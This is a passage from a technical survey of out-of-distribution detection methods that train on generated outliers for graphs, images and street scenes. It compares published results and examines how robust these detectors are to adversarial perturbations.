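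TIDE's AUROC was within a point of GOLD's on three of the five graphs, reaching 95.58% on Cora, 98.16% on Amazon and 99.27% on Coauthor. On Arxiv it was 72.72%, about one point below GOLD's. On Twitch, however, it was only 89.72%, with an FPR95 of 46.60%. Adding real outliers to TIDE's training lowered the FPR95 to 33.19%, still far above GOLD's 1.78%.

The bottleneck accounts for most of TIDE's gain on Cora. Adding it to GNNSafe raised AUROC from 91.20% to 95.18%, almost the same as GOLD's result, so better embeddings can help about as much as generated outliers on that graph. On Twitch, the bottleneck alone gave 73.50%, and adding the penalty for features and edges that remain related once the embedding is known raised this to 87.61%. Twitch is the only one of the five graphs where generated outliers outperformed every other method that doesn't use real outliers.

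In the TIDE paper, Wang and colleagues also added TIDE's objective to GOLD and reran both on five single tests, two of them on Pubmed and one on Citeseer, citation graphs that the GOLD paper does not use. AUROC and FPR95 were as follows, in per cent:

| Test | GNNSafe | TIDE | GOLD | GOLD with TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, held-out subjects | 93.19 / 29.55 | 93.70 / 28.84 | 95.36 / 21.20 | 94.85 / 18.86 |
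| Pubmed, changed edges | 92.45 / 47.81 | 97.25 / 12.97 | 88.01 / 11.57 | 91.13 / 5.52 |
| Pubmed, blended features | 95.18 / 27.62 | 97.44 / 12.53 | 87.28 / 6.98 | 93.15 / 3.80 |
| Amazon, blended features | 98.46 / 0.44 | 98.65 / 0.30 | 99.52 / 0.24 | 99.61 / 0.10 |
| Citeseer, changed edges | 79.87 / 74.45 | 91.89 / 38.41 | 78.09 / 65.98 | 78.61 / 44.97 |

The combination had a lower FPR95 than GOLD in every test and a higher AUROC in four of the five, so the two ideas seem to complement each other. But GOLD's generated outliers evidently do not help on every graph. On Citeseer, TIDE alone was much better than either version of GOLD, and GOLD's AUROC was below GNNSafe's.

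The Pubmed results should be read with caution because GOLD has a much lower AUROC than TIDE but a much higher AUPR (98.49% against 81.70% on blended features). This can happen when two evaluations treat different classes as positive, in which case their AUPR and FPR95 values aren't comparable.

GOLD's AUROC and FPR95 on that test also conflict. An FPR95 of 6.98% means that a threshold accepting 95% of familiar nodes also accepts 6.98% of outliers, so AUROC must be at least 0.95 × (1 − 0.0698), or 88.4%. The reported AUROC is 87.28%, so the two figures can hardly come from the same ranking of nodes.

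### Learning where to place an outlier

GOLD's generator only imitates, and nothing steers it towards regions where outliers would be useful. *Learning to Explore* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes policy-guided outlier synthesis (PGOS), which trains an agent to search for such regions and needs no class labels. PGOS can't be compared directly with GOLD because it detects whole unfamiliar graphs, such as molecules of a new kind, while GOLD flags single nodes within one graph.

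PGOS works in four stages:

1. An autoencoder learns an embedding for each training graph, while additional losses gather the embeddings into separate clusters.
2. An agent learns by reinforcement learning, which means by trial and reward, to move through the space between the clusters.
3. The decoder turns the points that the agent visits into artificial graphs, as many as there are training graphs.
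4. An existing detector, GOOD-D, trains on the real graphs and the artificial ones.

The agent's reward is never positive. For each cluster with radius r, it loses points when its distance d from the cluster's centre is less than r plus a safety margin δ:

penalty = ( 1 − (d − r)/δ )²

With r = 2 and δ = 1, the penalty is 4 at a distance of 1, 1 at the cluster's edge, 0.25 at a distance of 2.5, and 0 at distances of 3 or more. A sphere around all the training data keeps the agent from moving off into empty regions. The agent's training also encourages more varied moves near the edges of clusters.

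The reward depends only on the positions of the clusters, not on which artificial graphs the detector gets wrong, so the agent learns to find gaps in the data rather than weaknesses in the detector. The clusters also stay fixed while the agent learns, unlike the familiar embeddings in GOLD.

Sun and colleagues tested PGOS on ten pairs of datasets, training on one dataset in each pair and using the other as outliers. PGOS builds on GOOD-D, so comparing the two is the clearest test of the artificial graphs. AUROC was higher with PGOS on all ten pairs, and the average rose from 72.2% to 83.4%. The largest gain, from 55.7% to 75.2%, was for a detector trained on ClinTox molecules and tested on LIPO molecules.

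PGOS had the highest AUROC of all sixteen methods on five of the ten pairs. On another pair, BBBP and BACE, it reached 87.4%, while SIGNET, a detector that generates no outliers, reached 91.4%.

Much of the improvement seems to come from the agent. Without it, AUROC on a pair of film-industry networks fell from 85.4% to 76.8%, slightly below GOOD-D's 78.2%. Poorly placed artificial graphs may therefore be no better than none. The paper doesn't specify what replaced the agent in this test. In a separate plot, the agent's samples lie further from the training data than random noise around the midpoint between two clusters.

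### Writing outliers with a language model

In many graphs, each node has text, such as the abstract of a paper. A language model can write text for a node that does not exist. LECT, the method introduced in *LLM-Enhanced Energy Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text-Attributed Graphs* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses this to create pseudo-outliers with both text and edges.

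LECT first adds empty nodes to the training graph and connects each to randomly chosen familiar nodes, with no more connections per empty node than there are classes. It then uses a series of prompts to have the language model identify the general field from the list of familiar classes, choose a category outside them, consider the classes of the connected nodes, and write a text for the new node. Some prompts are for categories close to the familiar ones and others for distant ones, so LECT generates both near and far outliers.

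Because these outliers have neighbours, unlike GOLD's generated embeddings, the graph network can process them like any other node.

LECT also avoids the fixed energy margins that GOLD has to tune for each graph. It compares the energies of connected nodes instead. For a familiar node with energy E_in, connected to a pseudo-outlier with energy E_out, the first loss is:

pair loss = max( 0, γ − (E_out − E_in) )

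The outlier's energy has to exceed its neighbour's by at least γ. If the familiar node has an energy of −4 and the outlier −3, a γ of 2 gives a loss of 1. The second loss takes a familiar node with one familiar neighbour and one pseudo-outlier as neighbours. Its energy should differ less from the familiar neighbour's than the outlier's energy exceeds its own:

triplet loss = max( 0, |E_neighbour − E_in| − (E_out − E_in) )

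With a familiar neighbour at −3.5, the difference is 0.5 on the familiar side and 1 on the outlier's side, so this loss is already 0. LECT still needs a value for γ, but γ sets a gap between energies rather than their absolute level.

Ma and colleagues tested LECT on six datasets and found that it detected outliers better than existing methods while classifying familiar nodes well. Such tests could be easier than real use because the new nodes have random connections, whereas real papers on an unfamiliar subject mostly cite one another. A network might therefore learn to recognise random connections instead of unfamiliar content.

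The other concern is that the language model can use information from outside the training graph. If a benchmark holds out some subjects of a citation graph, a model prompted for a category close to the remaining subjects may well generate a held-out one. The detector would then train on descriptions of its own test outliers, which is much closer to exposure to real outliers than training on anything GOLD's generator can produce from the training graph.

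## Can a fixed sampling rule replace a generator that adapts?

Most image methods draw pseudo-outliers by a fixed rule, such as taking unlikely points from a distribution fitted to the training embeddings, instead of training a generator against the detector. If training reapplies the rule to the current embeddings at every step, the samples change as the network does. This differs from the frozen generator in GOLD's graph experiments, which was trained only once and did much worse on Twitch than one that kept retraining.

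### Sampling the tails of a Gaussian

Many later papers start from the rule that Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, proposed under the name virtual outlier synthesis. They developed it mainly for object detectors, which are networks that draw a box around each object in a photograph and classify what the box contains. VOS assumes that the embeddings of each class k follow a Gaussian distribution with its own mean μ_k and a covariance Σ that all classes share. Each training step then works like this:

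1. Add the newest embeddings of each class to a queue and drop the same number of old ones.
2. Compute μ_k and Σ from the queues.
3. Draw samples from each class's Gaussian and keep those whose density is below a small threshold ε.
4. Multiply each kept sample v by the weights of the final layer to get its logits, and compute its energy.
5. Update the network on its ordinary losses plus β times an uncertainty loss.

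The uncertainty loss has the same form as GOLD's, with 1 − P(ID) in place of P(out). VOS computes P(ID) as follows:

P(ID) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(φ(E)) )

Here φ is a small network whose only input is the energy E. If φ(E) were 2(E + 3), a familiar object with an energy of −4.04 would have a P(ID) of 0.89, and a pseudo-outlier with an energy of −1.50 would have a P(ID) of 0.05. VOS uses P(ID) as its score at test time. Du and colleagues call this loss free of hyperparameters because it doesn't need the two energy margins that Liu and colleagues had to tune, but β, ε and the queue length still have to be set.

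They trained detectors on everyday photographs (PASCAL VOC) and driving scenes (BDD100K), then tested them on images without any of the training classes. All the figures below use the same ResNet-50 backbone. FPR95, in per cent:

| Trained on | Test outliers | Energy score, no outliers | GAN outliers | VOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | MS-COCO | 56.9 | 60.9 | 47.5 |
| PASCAL VOC | OpenImages | 58.7 | 60.0 | 51.3 |
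| BDD100K | MS-COCO | 60.1 | 57.0 | 44.3 |
| BDD100K | OpenImages | 55.0 | 50.6 | 35.5 |

The GAN column uses the method of Lee and colleagues, so it allows a direct comparison between a trained generator and VOS's sampling rule, which did better in all four tests. But the GAN generated pixels while VOS generated embeddings, so the comparison doesn't show whether a generator of embeddings, such as GOLD's, would also have done worse. VOS did not reduce the detectors' accuracy on known objects. On driving scenes, CSI, a contrastive training method, came within three points of VOS.

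### How far out is a low-likelihood sample?

The illustrations in the VOS paper use points in a plane, where unlikely samples lie well away from the data. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, where the geometry is different.

A linear change of coordinates turns any Gaussian into a standard one, so the standard case is enough. In 512 dimensions, the squared distance of a sample from the centre is a sum of 512 squared standard normal numbers. That sum averages 512 and has a standard deviation of 32. The distance itself is therefore about 22.6, with a spread of only 0.7. Now suppose one draws 10,000 samples and keeps only the least likely:

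| Dimensions | Average distance from the centre | Rarest of 10,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| 128 | 11.3 | 14.1 | 1.25 |
| 512 | 22.6 | 25.4 | 1.12 |

In two dimensions, the rarest sample lies three and a half times as far from the center as an average one, but in 512 dimensions it lies only 12% farther out. It is also hardly more isolated there, since it is about 34 from an ordinary sample and two ordinary samples are about 32 apart.

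Low-likelihood samples are therefore close to the edge of the data, as near-boundary samples should be. But the small difference between them and familiar samples is a problem for a loss that acts on the energy. Each logit is a linear function of the embedding, so it depends on the sample's position along a single direction. Along any direction chosen beforehand, familiar embeddings deviate from their class mean by about 1 and the rarest samples by about 1.12. So the energies of the two groups must overlap almost completely at the start of training, and only changes to the network can separate them.

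The calculation also assumes that the familiar embeddings are Gaussian. If their distribution has heavier tails, many training examples lie farther out than the samples that VOS labels as outliers. VOS can also never place an outlier at the Gaussian's centre, because the density is highest there. Yet in 512 dimensions almost no embedding lies at the centre, and an input that activates the network only weakly might well end up near it.

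### Nearest neighbours instead of Gaussians

*Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023) drops the Gaussian assumption. Its method, NPOS, scales the training embeddings to length 1 and measures the distance from each to its k-th nearest neighbour. It treats the embeddings with the largest distances as boundary samples. It then adds Gaussian noise to each boundary sample several times and keeps the noisy copy farthest from the training data, again measured by k-th nearest neighbour distance.

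Suppose four embeddings lie on a unit circle at 0°, 10°, 20° and 60°, with k = 2. The one at 60° is the boundary sample because it has the largest distance to its second-nearest neighbor, 0.85. If the noise produces candidates at 50° and 75°, their distances are 0.52 and 0.92, so NPOS keeps the one at 75°.

The size of the noise matters a great deal in high dimensions. Noise with a standard deviation of σ in each of 512 coordinates has a length of about 22.6σ. At σ = 0.1, that is more than twice the length of the original embedding, so the result is mostly noise. At σ = 0.022, the noise is about half as long as the embedding. Too little noise can leave samples within the training data. *OVOR* (2024), which uses outliers to help a model learn new classes over time, warns that NPOS can produce such samples. Their energies are very far from the target for outliers, so they have a large influence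 on the loss.

Tao and colleagues tested NPOS on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. The outliers were images of plants, textures and scenes, with the scenes taken from two collections. NPOS had an average FPR95 of 5.8%, compared with 19.2% for VOS, 19.3% for the energy score and 17.9% for the nearest-neighbour score KNN. All four methods fine-tuned CLIP, which had already been trained to match images with captions from a very large collection.

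The same rules look much weaker with an ordinary ResNet-34. *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an FPR95 on ImageNet-100 of 44.0% for NPOS, 49.0% for VOS and 48.7% for the energy score without outliers. KNN, which needs no retraining, did better than all three, at 41.4%. NPOS also lowered accuracy on familiar images from 87.6% to 85.4%. So the very low figure in the NPOS paper depends on a good pre-trained network as well as on the rule.

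A simpler rule doesn't need a distribution or noise. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the backgrounds of the training images. Before a convolutional network averages its features into one embedding, it has a separate feature vector for each region of the image. If the network gives the correct class a very low probability for a region, such as the branch behind a bird, the method treats that region's vector z as an outlier and adds a penalty:

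background loss = average over background vectors of [ max(0, ‖z‖ − μ) ]

Shorter vectors generally produce smaller logits and therefore higher energy. The rule's outliers come from real photographs, but they can only cover unfamiliar things that look like the backgrounds in the training set.

### From embeddings to images

An outlier image passes through every layer of a network, so the earlier layers can learn from it directly, whereas an outlier embedding passes only through the last layers. Several methods therefore use a pre-trained diffusion model, usually Stable Diffusion, to generate outlier images.

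Dream-OOD (Du et al., 2023) first trains an image encoder so that each picture's embedding lies close to CLIP's embedding of its class name. Stable Diffusion generates images from text embeddings of this kind. The method then takes an embedding from a low-likelihood region, substitutes it for the class name in a prompt such as "A picture of [class]", and gives the prompt to Stable Diffusion.

Liao and colleagues object that low-likelihood regions need not lie near the boundaries between classes. Their method, BOOD, finds those boundaries by the signed gradient steps that PGD uses, applied to embeddings instead of pixels. It works as follows:

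1. Move each training embedding in the direction that raises its classification loss and count the steps until the predicted class changes.
2. Select the 5% of embeddings that needed the fewest steps.
3. Move these across the boundary and two steps beyond it.
4. Decode the results into images, 1,000 for each class.
5. Train a new classifier on the real and generated images, with an uncertainty loss like that of VOS.

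The two-feature classifier from the discussion of PGD shows a risk in step 3. Three steps of 0.1 from (0.6, 0.4) change the prediction from A to B, with a probability of 0.52 for B, and two more steps raise that probability to 0.67. The extra steps move the point toward B as well as away from A, so an image decoded from there could simply show a B. Liao and colleagues tried zero to five extra steps and got the best results with two.

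Moving the embeddings mattered a lot in their CIFAR-100 ablation. Decoding the boundary embeddings without moving them gave an AUROC of 7.8%, which means the detector usually scored outliers as more familiar than CIFAR-100 images. Moving randomly chosen embeddings across the boundary gave 89.8%, and the full method gave 97.4%. The images decoded from unmoved embeddings presumably looked like ordinary CIFAR-100 images, but training labelled them as outliers. Generated images pass through the same encoder as the familiar ones, and it can't separate the two groups if they look alike. GOLD's near-copies avoid this problem because they bypass the encoder.

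*GOOD* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) prompts Stable Diffusion for an ordinary picture of a training class, without altering the prompt's embedding, and steers the image during generation. At each step, the diffusion model estimates the final clean image, and an existing classifier scores how unfamiliar that estimate is. The method then shifts the image along the gradient that raises this score. It generated 12,500 images with energy as the score and 10,500 with nearest-neighbour distance.

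This gradient points the opposite way from the one in Adversarial Outlier Exposure, which makes outliers look more familiar. GOOD moves images to where the classifier's energy is already high, so the classifier may have little left to learn from them, as with Lee and colleagues' GAN. Gao and colleagues deal with this by starting from a known class and mixing images from 25 combinations of step sizes, so that some remain close to the training data.

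The following results all use ResNet-34 and give FPR95 and then AUROC, in per cent, averaged over the test sets:

| Method | Source of outliers | ImageNet-100 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | None | 48.7 / 89.5 | 80.2 / 77.1 |
| KNN | None | 41.4 / 91.2 | 74.3 / 79.5 |
| VOS | Embeddings | 49.0 / 90.0 | 74.0 / 79.5 |
| NPOS | Embeddings | 44.0 / 89.0 | 46.7 / 85.9 |
| Dream-OOD | Diffusion images | 38.8 / 92.0 | 40.3 / 90.2 |
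| BOOD | Diffusion images | 35.4 / 92.4 | 10.7 / 97.4 |
| GOOD, energy score | Diffusion images | 30.8 / 92.8 | – |
| GOOD, full method | Diffusion images | 17.7 / 96.3 | 19.5 / 94.7 |

Generated images helped more than generated embeddings on both datasets, but the size of the gain varied widely. BOOD's FPR95 was 30 points lower than Dream-OOD's on CIFAR-100 but only 3 points lower on ImageNet-100. GOOD's comparison on CIFAR-100 omits BOOD, although BOOD's published result on that dataset is better.

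GOOD's best figure on ImageNet-100 also needs a correction. The full method combines two scores, the energy E and the nearest-neighbour distance D:

score = w · D + (1 − w) · E, with w = 1 − exp( −a · KL(test distances ‖ ID distances) )

The weight w depends on how distances in the whole test set differ from those of familiar images, so the detector has information about the outliers before it classifies them. In use, inputs may arrive one at a time, and if outliers are rare, this difference will be close to zero and the score will depend almost entirely on energy. The fairer figure is 30.8%, which is still the lowest of the energy-based results in the table. About two-fifths of GOOD's improvement over the plain energy score comes from the combined score rather than the generated images.

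Each of these rankings comes from a paper that proposes one of the ranked methods. The two papers behind the table also report identical numbers for the older methods on ImageNet-100, so their agreement is not a replication.

### Outliers at a measured distance

Two methods from 2026 return to embeddings and control how far out the samples lie. Karzanov and Detyniecki aim at near-OOD data, and their method, GCOS, looks for directions in which the familiar embeddings hardly vary. For each class, it finds the directions that account for the last 10% or so of the variance. It then starts at the class mean and moves along one of them:

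outlier = μ + α · v

GCOS sets the distance α using familiar images held back for calibration. It measures how unusual each image is by its Mahalanobis distance, which measures deviation in each direction relative to the data's spread in that direction. It then picks α at random from the range that would make the outlier more unusual than 95% to 99% of these images.

If the embeddings were Gaussian in 512 dimensions, this would put the outlier about 24 standard deviations from the mean. That is slightly closer than the rarest VOS sample, but the GCOS outlier deviates along only one direction, while a VOS sample deviates by about one standard deviation in every direction. Any part of the network that responds to the GCOS outlier's direction can therefore detect it much more easily.

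Karzanov and Detyniecki reran several earlier methods on four tasks. One of the baselines is NCIS, which extends Dream-OOD with a more flexible model of each class. The table gives AUROC, in per cent:

| Familiar data | Outliers | No outlier training | VOS | Dream-OOD | NCIS | GCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Digits in swapped colours | 85.6 | 94.7 | 96.0 | 96.7 | 99.5 |
| Ten dog breeds | Five other breeds | 88.4 | 99.3 | 79.0 | 99.4 | 99.6 |
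| Intact industrial parts | Defective parts | 94.9 | 80.4 | 94.7 | 96.5 | 95.6 |
| Retinas, five stages of diabetic disease | Other eye diseases | 69.7 | 70.5 | 73.4 | 75.3 | 79.2 |

A fixed rule can do harm. VOS lowered performance by more than 14 points on industrial parts, and Dream-OOD lowered it by 9 on dog breeds. GCOS did better than training without outliers in every task, though by less than a point on industrial parts. The digit test is also harder to interpret, because a detector does well on it by rejecting a 3 in an unusual colour, which a model that generalises well should still recognise as a 3.

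The differences on two of the tasks may come from very few images. For dogs, the five methods in the table have FPR95 values of 80%, 5%, 80%, 10% and 0%. All are multiples of 5%, which is what a test with 20 outliers would produce, although the paper lists 856. In that case, GCOS's lead over VOS would be a single image. The values for industrial parts are consistent with a test of 65 outliers.

The sign of the score in GCOS also needs checking before reimplementation. The loss should give familiar embeddings lower energy than outliers, but the score printed in the paper lacks the minus sign that energy has, which would push the two in the wrong directions.

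In *VMF-GOS*, Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026) work with long-tailed data, in which some classes have far more examples than others. In their version of CIFAR-100, the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest. They scale embeddings to length 1 and model each class with a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is similar to a Gaussian but for directions. It has a mean direction μ and a concentration κ, which is higher when the class's embeddings lie closer together.

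In d dimensions, with t as the cosine of the angle between an embedding and μ, the quantity ξ = 2κ(1 − t) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with d − 1 degrees of freedom when κ is large. Its mean and standard deviation are therefore known in advance. VMF-GOS picks ξ between two and three standard deviations above the mean, converts it back to t, and builds the outlier:

outlier = t · μ + √(1 − t²) · u

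Here u is a random direction perpendicular to μ. With 512 dimensions and κ = 5,000, familiar embeddings lie about 18.4° from μ and the outliers between 19.5° and 20.1°. About 2.6% of familiar embeddings would lie more than 19.5° from μ. The rule draws equally many outliers for every class, but for the smallest classes it has to estimate μ and κ from only a few images.

Peng and colleagues compare their method with outlier exposure and with EAT and PATT, two methods for long-tailed data that also train on real outliers. DARL, like VMF-GOS, uses none and blends training images instead. The table gives AUROC and then accuracy on familiar images, in per cent:

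| Method | Real outliers | Long-tailed CIFAR-10 | Long-tailed CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 89.8 / 73.8 | 72.9 / 39.0 |
| EAT | Yes | 92.9 / 81.3 | 74.4 / 46.1 |
| PATT | Yes | 91.6 / 84.8 | 76.3 / 50.1 |
| DARL | No | 88.7 / 77.6 | 70.4 / 39.5 |
| VMF-GOS | No | 91.7 / 84.8 | 77.1 / 51.0 |

On average, the VMF-GOS rule matches or beats most methods that use real outliers. Much of its lead on CIFAR-100 comes from one test set, house numbers, where it reached 98.4% against 83.1% for EAT. Over the other five test sets, EAT averages 73.9% and VMF-GOS 72.8%. VMF-GOS was about 10 points behind EAT on textures and on scenes from the Places collection.

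The result also depends on the score. VMF-GOS uses ODIN, which slightly perturbs each test image before scoring it. With the plain energy score, its AUROC on CIFAR-100 falls from 77.1% to 70.3%, below that of outlier exposure. The paper's ablation doesn't fully isolate the outliers' effect, because the main loss also reshapes the familiar classes. The one term that only separates the energies of familiar embeddings from those of outliers added 1.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 on CIFAR-10.

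### Objects that the detector never boxes

VOS scores the boxes that an object detector proposes, so it can't flag an object that never gets a box. This limitation matters on roads, and Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* that ordinary detectors learn to treat unlabelled objects as background.

SynOE-OD paints unusual objects into street photographs. ChatGPT supplied a list of 90 kinds of object, and Stable Diffusion painted them over known objects or onto empty road. Grounding DINO, a detector that finds whatever a text prompt names, then checked each result. It tightened the box around a successful object and discarded the box if nothing had appeared. If the diffusion model had just replaced one car with another, the team restored the original image. The final training set had 10,702 images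 with 15,604 painted outliers. A detector trained on this set learned to box the outliers and label them as one extra class.

Ilyas and colleagues retrained VOS on the same street scenes, without the painted objects, and tested both methods on real obstacles. They also included a detector without outlier training and counted all its detections as outliers. The table gives the number of objects found, with false detections in brackets:

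| Test set | Objects | No outliers | VOS | SynOE-OD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 557 | 142 (144) | 16 (17) | 474 (471) |
| RoadAnomaly | 731 | 445 (6,772) | 291 (2,359) | 419 (1,222) |
| LostAndFound | 1,928 | 553 (3,932) | 334 (921) | 1,245 (2,565) |

VOS found only 2.9% of the objects in RoadObstacle, compared with 85.2% for SynOE-OD. VOS did well on PASCAL VOC and BDD100K, but those tests measured only whether the detector could recognise an outlier inside a box it had already drawn. SynOE-OD still produced about as many false detections as correct ones on RoadObstacle, and more on the other two sets.

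The painted objects lowered average precision, a combined measure of finding and classifying objects, from 40.8% to 38.8% on known classes. It fell most for rare classes such as bicycles and trailers, partly because the outliers had replaced some of their examples. Using a quarter of the outliers gave most of the gain and lowered average precision on known classes by less than half a percentage point.

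### Does "no real outliers" still hold?

Nobody has to collect or label outliers for Dream-OOD, BOOD, GOOD or SynOE-OD. But Stable Diffusion's training pictures almost certainly included plants, rooms and textures like those in the test sets, so the images it generates bring some of that information into training. VOS, GCOS and VMF-GOS have no such source when the network is trained from scratch, and neither does GOLD. The CLIP version of NPOS does have one.

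Ilyas and colleagues partly tested whether this reveals the test objects in advance. Of the 90 kinds of object on ChatGPT's list, 20 also appeared in the test sets. Removing those 20 lowered average precision by at most 1.5 points for a detector called DINO-DETR. For Grounding DINO the largest loss was 3.6 points, but removing 20 kinds that did not appear in the tests lowered its precision by 4.1. The loss therefore seems to come from reduced variety rather than from missing the particular test objects. However, the experiment did not change the detectors' pre-training. DINO-DETR had already learned from MS-COCO, whose classes include sheep, and RoadAnomaly contains flocks of sheep.

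A generator's outside knowledge helps only on data similar to what it was trained on. Liao and colleagues expect BOOD to do worse on data far from the diffusion model's training data, and Gao and colleagues attribute the difficulty of generating useful outliers for textures to Stable Diffusion's training data. Dream-OOD's lack of improvement on the industrial parts is consistent with this. Suitable real outliers are also hardest to find for specialised data of this kind.

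A method that relies on a pre-trained model should also beat that model used directly. On ImageNet-100, Tao and colleagues report an FPR95 of 24.7% for CLIP without fine-tuning, when it only compares each image with the class names. This is lower than the 38.8% of Dream-OOD and the 35.4% of BOOD, which both use CLIP's text embeddings to make their outliers. The CLIP detector is a different and larger network than their ResNet-34, so the comparison provides little evidence about the outliers, but it does show that CLIP may be more useful for detection than the images made with it.

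The street scenes allow a closer comparison because Grounding DINO can detect obstacles without further training. Fine-tuning it with the painted outliers raised its average precision from 48.3% to 54.3% on RoadObstacle, from 19.5% to 29.3% on RoadAnomaly, and from 26.4% to 29.2% on LostAndFound.

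## Do generated outliers protect a detector from deliberate attack?

A detector can do well on natural outliers and still fail almost completely under deliberate attack. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, tested VOS, which trains on generated outliers, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers. Its AUROC fell from 87.9% on the original images to 4.2% after an attack that changed each pixel by at most 8/255. Image detectors that train on other kinds of generated outliers fail similarly, unless they are also trained to resist perturbations.

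### What the attacker changes

An attacker can perturb an outlier until the detector accepts it, or perturb a familiar input until the detector rejects it. Both attacks can use PGD, following the gradient of the detector's score instead of the classification loss. If the score is higher for less familiar inputs, as with energy, the attacker raises it for a familiar input and lowers it for an outlier.

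Results on natural outliers are weak evidence about robustness to deliberate attack, because natural variation rarely changes an image in the direction that affects the score most. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. Suppose the detector's score is a weighted sum of these numbers, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. If each number moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the changes mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.02. An attacker who chooses the sign of each change can move the score by 0.96 with changes of the same size.

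Suppose familiar images score 0 and outliers score 1. If an attack on both groups moves the familiar images to 0.96 and the outliers to 0.04, AUROC drops from 100% to 0%, which is worse than the 50% expected from chance. An attack on both groups is much harder to withstand than an attack on one because it closes the gap between their scores from both sides.

A test of a detector's robustness has to attack its detection score. OSAD, an earlier defence, combines training on perturbed images with layers that remove noise, and its developers had tested it by attacking the classifier. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* compares the two kinds of attack on familiar CIFAR-10 images. OSAD's detection AUROC was 82.7% without an attack, 81.3% when the attack targeted its classifications, and 54.4% when the attack targeted its detection score.

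### ATD and its generator

The same paper, which introduced the detector ATD in 2022, attacked earlier detectors with perturbations of 8/255. ALOE's own main tests had used 1/255, so the ATD team retrained it and the other defences at the larger budget. The table gives AUROC for CIFAR-10, in per cent, averaged over eight sets of outliers:

| Detector | No attack | Familiar images attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
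|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance | 99.5 | 13.6 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| OpenGAN on embeddings | 97.1 | 47.3 | 42.5 | 26.6 |
| ALOE | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| HAT with OpenMax | 82.1 | 61.3 | 64.8 | 41.5 |
| ATD | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |

HAT is a form of adversarial training designed to lose less accuracy on clean images, and OpenMax is a score computed from a recalibrated version of the classifier's outputs. Combining them gave the best earlier result when both groups were attacked, but that result was still below chance.

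That finding depends on how severe the test is. Several earlier defences stayed above 50% when the attack covered only one group, which the paper describes as the more reasonable test in practice. At half the budget, HAT with OpenMax reached 63.3% even when the attack covered both groups.

ATD has three networks. A feature extractor, trained in advance with HAT, turns images into embeddings. A generator turns random noise into artificial embeddings, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that an embedding comes from familiar data. With f as the extractor, the objective is:

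min over the generator, max over D, of [ average over ID data of log( min over δ of D(f(x + δ)) ) + a · average over real outliers of log( 1 − max over δ of D(f(x′ + δ)) ) + (1 − a) · average over random noise z of log( 1 − D(G(z)) ) ]

PGD perturbs each familiar image to look unfamiliar and each real outlier to look familiar. It does not perturb the generated embeddings, because the ATD paper treats samples that fool the discriminator as already adversarial. The paper calls the result "implicit robustness".

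The argument has a gap. PGD starts from a particular outlier and searches within a few brightness levels of it for a version that fools the detector. The generator can produce any embedding that the discriminator accepts, including ones that no slightly altered outlier would have. Its samples also enter the network after the extractor, so they can't make the extractor less sensitive to pixel changes.

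ATD also relies on real outliers. The team trained it on Food-101, a set of food photographs, with the weight a set to 0.5, and used images of house numbers to choose the best discriminator during training. Without real outliers, the paper says, perturbing the familiar images makes the discriminator hard to train. The generator can then fool it easily without covering a wide range of outliers.

### How much does the generator contribute?

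None of ATD's ablations removes only the generator, so its contribution has to be inferred from detectors that differ in several ways. These are AUROCs on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Detector | No attack | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenGAN, generating images | 81.8 | 0.0 |
| OpenGAN, generating embeddings | 97.1 | 26.6 |
| ATD with an ordinary feature extractor | 70.6 | 2.9 |
| HAT with OpenMax, no outliers | 82.1 | 41.5 |
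| ATD without attacks in the discriminator's training | 94.7 | 51.1 |
| Full ATD | 94.3 | 69.3 |

ATD builds on OpenGAN, which has a generator but no training against perturbations. OpenGAN did worse than chance under attack, so a generator that fools the discriminator was clearly not enough to protect the detector.

The results are a little better with a robust extractor. Adding the generator, the food photographs and a discriminator raised AUROC under attack by about ten points over HAT with OpenMax, but the generator may account for only part of that gain. Perturbing the discriminator's training images then added another 18 points, while clean AUROC went from 94.7% to 94.3%.

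The team also tried perturbing the generated samples, but in a two-dimensional example this did not make the detector more robust to attacks on outliers. They suspect the samples change too much between epochs for the discriminator to learn from attacks on them. A version of ATD that generated images instead of embeddings reached about 55% with both groups attacked, whether or not training perturbed the generated images.

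ATD's robustness held up in further checks. AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks, lowered AUROC only from 69.3% to 68.8%. Perturbations computed on seven other detectors did much less damage to ATD, leaving its AUROC at 86.5% or higher.

However, ATD's results vary widely across the eight test sets in that average. *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2024) attacked ATD with 1,000 steps of PGD and reported each test set separately. ATD's AUROC was 92.8% on flowers and 89.3% on handwritten digits, but it was worse than chance on TinyImageNet (46.1%) and CIFAR-100 (37.1%). Those two sets most resemble ATD's training data, CIFAR-10, which also contains everyday objects and animals.

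### Does the distance of the outliers matter?

RODEO is a detector designed around this problem. Its generated outliers start as familiar images, and a text-guided diffusion model changes what they show:

1. Look up words close in meaning to each class name, such as "nail" for "screw", and discard near-synonyms. Add descriptions of damage, such as "a photo of a broken screw".
2. Add noise to a familiar image, stopping at a random point well before it becomes pure noise.
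3. Remove the noise step by step while CLIP, the model that matches images with captions, steers the image towards one of the new descriptions.
4. Discard the result if CLIP still matches it too closely with the original class.
5. Train a classifier with one extra class for outliers, using PGD to perturb both the familiar and the generated images.

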